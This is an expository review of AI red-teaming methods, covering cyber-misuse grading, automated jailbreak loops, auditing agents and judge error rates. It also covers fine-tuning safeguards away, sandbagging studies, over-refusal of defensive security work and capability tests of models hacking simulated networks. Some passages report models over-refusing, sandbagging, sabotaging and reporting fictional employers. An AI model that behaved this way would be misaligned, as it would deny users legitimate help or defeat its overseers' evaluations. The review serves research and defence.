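Hacking is especially hard to rate because attackers and defenders want the same tools. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how the data company Scale AI handles this. Scale does this testing for AI companies, businesses and governments and advertises thousands of trained red teamers, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing that the work needs specialists. Its argument for two separate scores is still convincing.

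Scale's graders score the user's request before they read the model's response, so that a harmless answer doesn't make the request look innocent or a dangerous one make it look malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who gets a working program only has to find a victim, while a user who gets an explanation also has to write the program.

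The two scores together determine the severity. Suppose the model writes a working program that scans a system for weaknesses. Scale counts this as a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a target. Scoring only the response would rate the two cases the same, and scoring only the topic would rate a lesson on ransomware the same as the ransomware itself. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

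In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 harmful requests written by people and used an automated judge to grade the answers. The worst model, which anyone can download, gave a harmful answer to 44% of the requests. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

A model could score a perfect 0% on that test by refusing everything, so Scale also counts wrongly refusing to help a defender as a failure. Its testers write four versions of a prompt on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

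*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), another study from Scale, used 2,390 real examples from a US student competition in defending computer networks and found that models tended to refuse legitimate defensive tasks whose wording resembled an attack. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the opposite problem. Three leading models refused a request, then complied with the same request when it had a different introduction. The paper recommends weighing the possible harm of the action itself against its value to defenders.

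Oathout and colleagues add that refusing a basic question protects nobody, because an attacker will use a more permissive model instead. This is true of a question about how a scanner works, but the argument is much less convincing for the most difficult attacks if only the best closed models can help with them.

### From a finding to a safeguard

After an exercise, OpenAI checks whether its existing policies cover each example. If they don't, staff decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This was unpleasant and could help with fraud. OpenAI built protections against it and a test that detects when the model's voice drifts from the approved ones.

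A single example makes a poor test, so developers expand it into many. For DALL-E 3, human testers found ways to get sexual images, images of self-harm and images likely to mislead people. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on the testers' requests. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passed requests to the image generator had refused each one or rewritten it safely. OpenAI could rerun this test on later versions far more cheaply than it could bring the testers back.

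The DEF CON organisers eventually adopted the same approach. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes a shift from collecting one-off prompts in 2023 to documenting flaws in 2024. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, companies still found the results hard to use in bulk, so the organisers asked for repeatable tests at the third event, each with a set of inputs and code to check the outputs.

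A repeatable test shows whether an old weakness has returned, but attackers will look for new ones. Microsoft therefore alternated between attacking and repairing its Phi-3 models over several rounds. A repair can create a new weakness, so testers need to attack the model again afterward.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that even after a request produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it will do so again or which similar requests would work. Outsiders know even less. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) compared six exercises and found that companies don't disclose all their methods.

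### The strain on testers

Unlike content moderators, who look at terrible material that other people have made, red teamers have to help make it, often by thinking and talking like someone they despise. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this active role brings its own dangers. They cite interviews and press accounts in which testers describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

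Testers can feel guilty about a conversation with a machine. Pendse and colleagues point to an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants knew that she wasn't real and still showed physical signs of stress, though the signs were weaker when she communicated only by text. Many testers are also not allowed to discuss what they have found, which makes matters worse.

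Other testers enjoy the work. Anthropic surveyed the people who reviewed its 2022 conversations, and their ratings averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive" on a scale from 0 to 4. This is reassuring but thin evidence, since it comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people. They could skip any conversation after a preview, and anyone who hated the job could have stopped. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is still little research on how common serious distress is.

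Most of the precautions cost little. Anthropic warned people about the content, let them avoid topics, encouraged breaks and paid reviewers by the hour so nobody had to rush through a quota. It also gave them a chat channel to talk with one another and the researchers. OpenAI recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. An employer that asks someone to spend weeks imitating a child abuser should provide all of these.

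### Who gets to test

Ahmad and colleagues consider the risk of harm especially worrying for testers from marginalised groups. The people best able to recognise an insult or threat against their group may also be the ones it hurts most, but if they don't take part, the developer loses their knowledge.

Language and geography exclude far more people. All of Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 lived in the United States, and about two-thirds of those who answered a survey had a college degree, twice the national share. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English, the safeguards carried over surprisingly well, even though Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English. But those languages are widely used, so the result is weak evidence about languages with less text online, or about places where people have different ideas of what is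 harmful.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance to bring in more outsiders. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack. The universities can spend the money on any safety research they choose, which protects their independence but doesn't guarantee that they will test anything for Microsoft. The gifts may also be small. NYU (2026) reported receiving $25,000, which is less than a researcher's annual salary.

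Skill is becoming a bigger barrier as companies move from chatbots to agents, models that take actions such as browsing websites. In October 2026 Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for leading developers, launched a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it will come across, such as a web page. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the public contest uses only models with safeguards, inside simulated environments. A person must direct every agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. Some private contests use models without safeguards, but only vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements may enter.

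The top performer in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical knowledge, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract more people.

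Cost also limits which organisations can do this testing. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise cost at least $60,000, and engineers and computing raised the total at least tenfold. A small developer can't easily pay for that, and even a large one can't repeat it for every new version of a model.

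## Automated testing

In automated testing, a program, usually another AI model, does most of the attacker's work, which makes the tests practical to repeat for every new version. An attacker model writes a test input, and the target, the model being tested, answers it. A judge, usually a third model, scores how harmful the answer is, and the attacker uses the scores to choose what to try next.

Perez and colleagues built this loop in 2022, with a classifier as the judge. The classifier flagged 18,444 of a chatbot's replies to the attacker's first half a million questions. The researchers then showed the attacker questions that had worked, trained it to imitate them, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success. After that last step, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible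 tended to produce replies that the classifier flagged.

### Rewarding variety

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explain why this happens and how to prevent it. In slightly simplified form, their attacker learns to maximise the average value of

*R*(*y*) − *βD* + *λN*(*x*)

Here *x* is the test input, *y* is the target's answer and *R*(*y*) is the judge's harm score. *D* measures how far the attacker's writing has drifted from that of an ordinary language model, and subtracting it discourages gibberish. *N*(*x*) is a novelty reward, which is higher the less *x* resembles inputs the attacker has already tried. The weights *β* and *λ* set how much these two terms matter.

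Suppose one question provokes a harmful answer 80% of the time, and fifty very different questions each do so 60% of the time. Without the novelty reward, the attacker gets its best average score by repeating only the first question, even though the developer would much rather know about all fifty-one. With the reward, the attacker scores less each time it repeats a question, so it tries others.

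Hong and colleagues rewarded the attacker for novelty, scoring each input by how much its wording and meaning differed from earlier ones. They also included a bonus for randomness, but that alone is not enough, because the attacker can choose at random among the same few questions. In one experiment, the attacker added a few words to the start of a film review to make the target continue it in a toxic way. It succeeded about as often as older methods, with much more varied inputs. Against models that follow instructions, it succeeded more often than the older methods and with more varied inputs.

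### From fixed lists to general attackers

By 2024 researchers had published so many automated attacks that it was hard to tell which worked best. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different set-ups for evaluating them. They offered a common test set of 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well everywhere. Larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones, whereas Ganguli and colleagues had found that models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they got larger.

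A fixed list of behaviours makes comparison easier, but it becomes outdated. When Anthropic announced Bloom, its tool for generating tests of a chosen behaviour, it explained that tests can leak into the training data of new models, and that models can improve so much that a test no longer measures what its designers cared about.

Some researchers start with a list of prompts and have a program vary them. RainbowPlus, for example, rewrites them to fit different combinations of harm and attack style. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas, so that the program rewrote each prompt as a particular person might. RainbowPlus alone succeeded in 11% of attempts against GPT-4o. With a political strategist as the persona it succeeded in 18%, and with a historical revisionist in 28%. With a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother, it succeeded in only 13%. Personas of ordinary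 users that the program invented as it ran produced the most varied prompts. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so any blind spot of the model could have affected all three steps.

Another weakness of attacker models trained by reinforcement learning is that they usually learn to satisfy a single judge, often a filter for toxic content, so they may be of little use when a developer needs to test for something else, such as malware. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tried to fix this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a marking scheme for the judge. A small model was then trained on one set of goals, and the researchers tested it on goals it had never seen, using separate detection programs to decide whether it had succeeded.

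On the goals it had practised, the attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85%. On unseen goals it rose only from 21% to 29%, though another version reached 38%. The gain on unseen goals is useful, but most of what the attacker learned did not transfer. Its success rate on some unseen goals was zero because the written instructions had changed the goal so much that the detector was checking for something else. Training also left the successful attacks slightly less varied than the untrained model's. The novelty term, which rewards variety, helped some runs but made others collapse, so it is harder to use in practice than the formula suggests.

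Other developers have automated the planning as well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses among more than 45 attacks and 130 scoring methods, runs the campaign and writes the report. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, and that about 85% of its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded without a person writing any code. All three work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the agent, so an outsider should repeat the test before anyone relies on the figures. The saving in labour is plausible, since testers spend much of their time connecting tools.

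### Auditing agents

Unlike these attackers, which all look for harmful answers, an auditing agent investigates how a model behaves throughout an invented situation, including when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Anthropic released the best-known one, Petri, as free software in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor, itself a language model, then writes the user's messages, invents tools for the target model and makes up their results. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something different. Finally, a judge scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

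Petri's first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic was grading its own model, and it acknowledged that Sonnet's tendency to treat scenarios as possible tests complicated the comparison. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see its results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri as a major part of its testing for whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

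The second version used 181 seed instructions, two different auditors and three different judges, which gave 181 × 2 × 3 = 1,086 scores for each model. Using several auditors and judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. But Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are meaningful mainly when compared with one another. The choice of seed instructions is largely arbitrary, and a model will get a higher deception score if half of them offer a chance to deceive than if a tenth do.

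Changing the auditor can change the result much more. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduces an auditing agent of the same name that tests coding agents as they carry out real actions, whereas Petri only simulates the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR. When the researchers gave Petri a stronger auditor model and ANCHOR's tasks, the score was still 12.9. They attribute the gap to ANCHOR's specially trained auditor and the software around it. A developer who had run only Petri could have concluded that Haiku needed few extra safeguards.

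The background material given to an auditor can affect the results of an audit. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving Petri's auditor a codebase sometimes reduced the amount of bad behaviour it drew out, and that transcripts of the target's past behaviour brought no convincing benefit. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor codebases along with real tool definitions and instructions. Its audits then became much harder to tell from real use (their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%), but the target's rate of cheating did not change significantly.

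### When the judge is wrong

The usual summary of an automated test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as producing the harmful behaviour. Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some harmful answers and wrongly flag some safe ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the rate that such a judge will report on average:

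reported rate = *c* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true failure rate, *c* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Take a model that really fails 1% of the time and a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. Most people would call that a good judge. In 10,000 answers, its verdicts would on average look like this:

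| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All answers | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The failure rate measured by the judge is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and 198 of its 288 flags, about 69%, are false. Safe answers outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the safe answers can produce more false flags than true ones. This problem gets worse as the target's true failure rate falls.

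A developer who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which amounts to

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the right answer. But when failures are rare, a small error in *f* can change the result a lot. If the developer took *f* to be 1% when it was really 2%, the formula would give 2.1% instead of 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends estimating the error rates from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled, and reporting the uncertainty. People would have to label roughly 750 safe answers to estimate a 2% rate of false flags to within about one percentage point, so automated testing still requires some human labour.

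Real judges can do far worse than the one in the example. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed about only 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The test was a little harder on these judges than it sounds, because every safe answer in the collection had already fooled one judge, which excluded the plain refusals that judges find easy. The human labellers were also fairly generous to the attacker, counting an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

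The loop makes judging harder because the attacker is rewarded according to the judge's score, so it can do well by finding answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more of this when they trained an attacker on one goal with a simple detection program. Mazeika and colleagues recommend scoring the final results with a judge that the attacker never trained against, and found that several earlier papers had not done this.

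### Trying again

Most models answer with some randomness, so a request that the target refuses today may work on the tenth or the hundredth attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

A request that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The model's attack success rate on this request is therefore 1% if the tester counts single attempts, or 63% if the tester counts requests that worked at least once. Both measures are legitimate, because the first describes an attacker who tries once and the second describes one who has a few hours and no limit on the number of requests.

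Comparing the success rates of two attacks is misleading when one rate counts many attempts at each request and the other counts only one. In an experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival attack on 31%. But they gave their own attack 392 attempts at each request and counted only a single final answer from the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

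Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often simply repeating a request works. They took 160 requests that other researchers had used to compare 17 attacks and sent each one, undisguised, to a Llama 2 model 50 times with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88% on that model under a slightly different judge, and many of the others had scored below 60%. Anyone who proposes a new attack should therefore first show that it works better than repeating the undisguised request.

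Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to flag a safe answer by mistake. Suppose the judge from the earlier example checks 100 answers to one request, all of them safe, and its errors are independent. The chance that it wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A target that never gave an unsafe answer would therefore appear to fail on about 87% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies this as a problem for attacks that sample many answers, including some that made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

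### Comparing success rates

A comparison of two attack success rates is sound only if both studies measured the same thing and their judges were about equally accurate. The studies need the same definition of harm and the same requests, or at least requests drawn in the same way. They should also give each attack the same number of attempts and combine the results in the same way. Even settings that seem trivial can matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the target's answers could change the rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods.

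The requests must also be harmful. The 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues reused included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how subscriptions on adult websites work. Of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they thought one clearly broke them, seven were borderline and two clearly did not break them. A model that answers a harmless request hasn't failed, so a high success rate on such requests gives a developer no reason to add a safeguard.

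Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it wrongly flags more of the first model's safe answers and misses more of the second's harmful ones, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Researchers found a similar problem in practice when two of their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Studies should therefore report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each type of attack.

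Few published rates meet all these conditions, and many papers don't explain their calculations well enough for a reader to check. Comparisons within one study are usually more reliable, such as those between the same model before and after a repair, with nothing else changed. Even then, one run is not enough. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that the rate can differ from one session to the next and suggests using results from repeated runs. I would treat differences of a few percentage points between papers as noise and would not choose a model based on them.

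### What automation misses

An automated search needs a program to judge the model's answers, and people can build one only for harms they have already thought of. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares the usual set-up to finding a needle in a haystack, and real red teaming to looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". A person can notice that something is wrong with an answer even if it breaks no rule on the list. A program that scores only for toxicity will pass a polite answer that gives a diabetic the wrong dose of insulin.

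People and programs also attack differently. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with some that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier project. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% from the untrained one. People were more often rude to the chatbot, while programs relied more on innocent questions, and a developer needs to know about both kinds of attack. Personas may narrow the gap, but a model imitating a yoga instructor can draw only on text about yoga instructors.

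Interpreting the results is another weak point. To test auditing agents, Anthropic built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour trained into them. Tools that produced accurate evidence often failed to help the agents, which sometimes barely used them or drew the wrong conclusion from what they found. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a smaller test in which a person working with an agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. The test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

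People are also better placed to investigate why a model did something. When Petri's early runs showed models reporting their fictional employers for wrongdoing, Anthropic's researchers varied the story to find out why. In some versions the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea, and models sometimes tried to report it anyway. The researchers suspected that the models were partly just following the plot of a familiar kind of story. Someone who saw only a high score for whistleblowing could have mistaken it for evidence of a strong conscience.

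## Measuring what a model can do without its safeguards

Most automated attacks target a model with its safeguards in place, so refusals can hide what the model can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI. In one of its tests, the company gave gpt-oss, its model that anyone can download, long written questions about the stages of creating a biological weapon. The model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and this copy scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%.

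The first score was low because gpt-oss already had one safeguard, its refusal training. A developer who saw only that score could conclude that the model needed no safeguards against this kind of misuse. To find out which safeguards a model needs, the developer has to test a version with as few of them as possible and then decide which to put back.

### Bringing out the full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. It often starts with a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests or has trained to stop refusing them. OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. That version refused almost nothing and did about as well as before on general science questions. Testers without a helpful-only model have to trick the model into answering, and they can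 easily mistake a failed trick for a lack of ability.

The model also needs tools, because without a way to run commands on a computer it can describe a cyberattack but not carry one out. Testers usually add a harness, software that runs the model in a loop, passes its commands to the tools and tracks its progress. The harness can matter as much as the model. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished the attack. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The firm sells cyber defence, so it benefits from alarming people, but its ranking is good evidence for the claim.

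More computing time lets a model reason for longer and recover from mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt on one simulated network, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Testers can also let the model retry a task, which raises its chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking puzzles. The right number of attempts depends on the risk scenario, because hundreds of failures don't matter to someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer but would probably expose someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network.

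The most demanding method is to train the model further in the dangerous subject itself. This takes expertise, specialised data and a lot of computing power, so it mainly simulates attackers who have all three.

### Matching the attacker's means

Appendix 3.2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to elicit a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, which must minimise the risk that the test fails to bring out an ability and the risk that the model deceives the testers. The appendix mentions most of the methods above, including tools, computing time and further training.

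Testers must at least match the attackers in the risk scenario, so their methods depend on who those attackers are. The four petty criminals in the hospital example could download a harness and spend part of their €20,000 on repeated attempts, but they could hardly retrain a model. A government's hackers could, so testers would need to try further training when the scenario involves them. If a model is downloadable, amateurs can also use whatever skilled people publish, and "uncensored" versions of many such models are already online.

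The tests must also match how the company expects people to use the model. If it plans to sell the model inside a coding product that can run programs, testing it in a plain chat window isn't enough. The company must also consider any uses of similar models that it knows about, unless it can rule them out for its own model.

Appendix 3.4 gives testing teams access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". A company that has never made a helpful-only model can therefore offer its least protected version, which may still refuse many requests. The same appendix partly makes up for this weakness by requiring enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the scores.

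The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared Appendix 3.2 with what eight companies had reported about models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in tests on weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI reported using them where relevant but did not specify which tests. Google DeepMind reported giving its model 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests. The institute found no mention of any elicitation method from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These companies may have done the work without describing it, but the lack of reporting is still worrying, especially since anyone can download and retrain Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, three of the five models.

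### Abilities that a test misses

Under-elicitation happens when a model has an ability and the testers fail to bring it out. This makes the model look less capable than it is, so the developer may add too few safeguards. Testers can check for it by putting in more effort and seeing whether the score rises. If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the model can probably do more. GPT-4o's progress on the UK institute's simulated network stopped well before it had used 10 million tokens, so more tokens would probably not have helped. But a flat score applies only to the methods the testers tried, and a better harness might raise it.

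Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because the model itself performs below its ability. A model might do this if, for example, it learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions. Giving it more time or better tools may not help.

Researchers hide a known ability in a model and check whether testers can recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the request contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often brought back the full ability without the password. It could also bring back other hidden abilities the examples did not cover. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers had no examples but could grade the model's answers.

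In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which hid an ability, and a second team tried to work out which ones but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct example consistently brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

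Such false alarms matter fairly little for choosing safeguards. An attacker could train the model in the same way, so the developer needs to know about the ability whether or not the model was hiding it. A more serious concern is that training may not bring out the abilities of a model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it as easily as those of a model that researchers locked on purpose. Outside testers who can only send requests to a model can't use this method, which is a good reason to give them deeper access.

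### gpt-oss: training a model for misuse

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods, and kept the resulting models private.

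For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. It was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they used another model, o3, to insert errors into existing procedures for gpt-oss to practise on. For hacking, they trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately insecure program to find a hidden piece of text, and they blocked websites that contained the solutions.

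OpenAI compared the results with its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed o3 below this threshold. The retrained gpt-oss beat a helpful-only version of o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than the downloadable DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

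Training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. No model, including o3, succeeded on OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. The researchers attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early. They tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the original model. Keeping the model private was the strongest safeguard available, and OpenAI used the test as evidence that this safeguard was unnecessary.

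The method is much better than counting refusals in the released version, which other developers had mostly reported for their downloadable models. The attacker OpenAI imagined was also far more capable than most real ones. But the company was judging a product it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they used fairly simple harnesses and small training sets, and a real attacker might therefore get further. However, they did not retrain the rival downloadable models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

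They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look harmless by comparison even as the models become dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview: restricting access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

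Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. As in the hospital example, restricting access kept the ability available to defenders.

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It assessed finding software flaws and exploiting them separately, since an attacker has to do both. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview,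 or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it.

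Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI tools had already scanned. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

The review supports Anthropic's decision reasonably well. The clearest gain was in exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into an attack, and Epoch expected that wide access would force software makers to repair flaws much faster. The decision was also temporary. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

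### The UK's simulated company network

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder networks and published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

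Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it and expected it to resist attack for some time. Unlike many such simulations, it had no planted route for a good attacker to find, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that its designers had put the network through a security review. The models worked without human help and with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking turned off.

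GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. Twelve successes are enough for a fairly confident estimate, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Almost any attacker could afford either amount. Sixteen months earlier, every model OpenAI tested for the gpt-oss release had failed on much easier networks.

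Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports two conditions that made the models' work easier: a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters more, because a team that notices an intruder can disconnect machines and close accounts. The test did not measure how often a team would have noticed these models or how it would have responded.

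In its earlier simulations, the institute recorded when models set off alarms but did not lower their scores for it, according to a passage from its paper quoted in dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A model that sets off every alarm is much less of a threat to a bank with guards on duty all night. But plenty of organisations have nobody watching at night, and a test without defenders is fairly realistic for them. Measuring how much a security team helps would require repeating the test with one.

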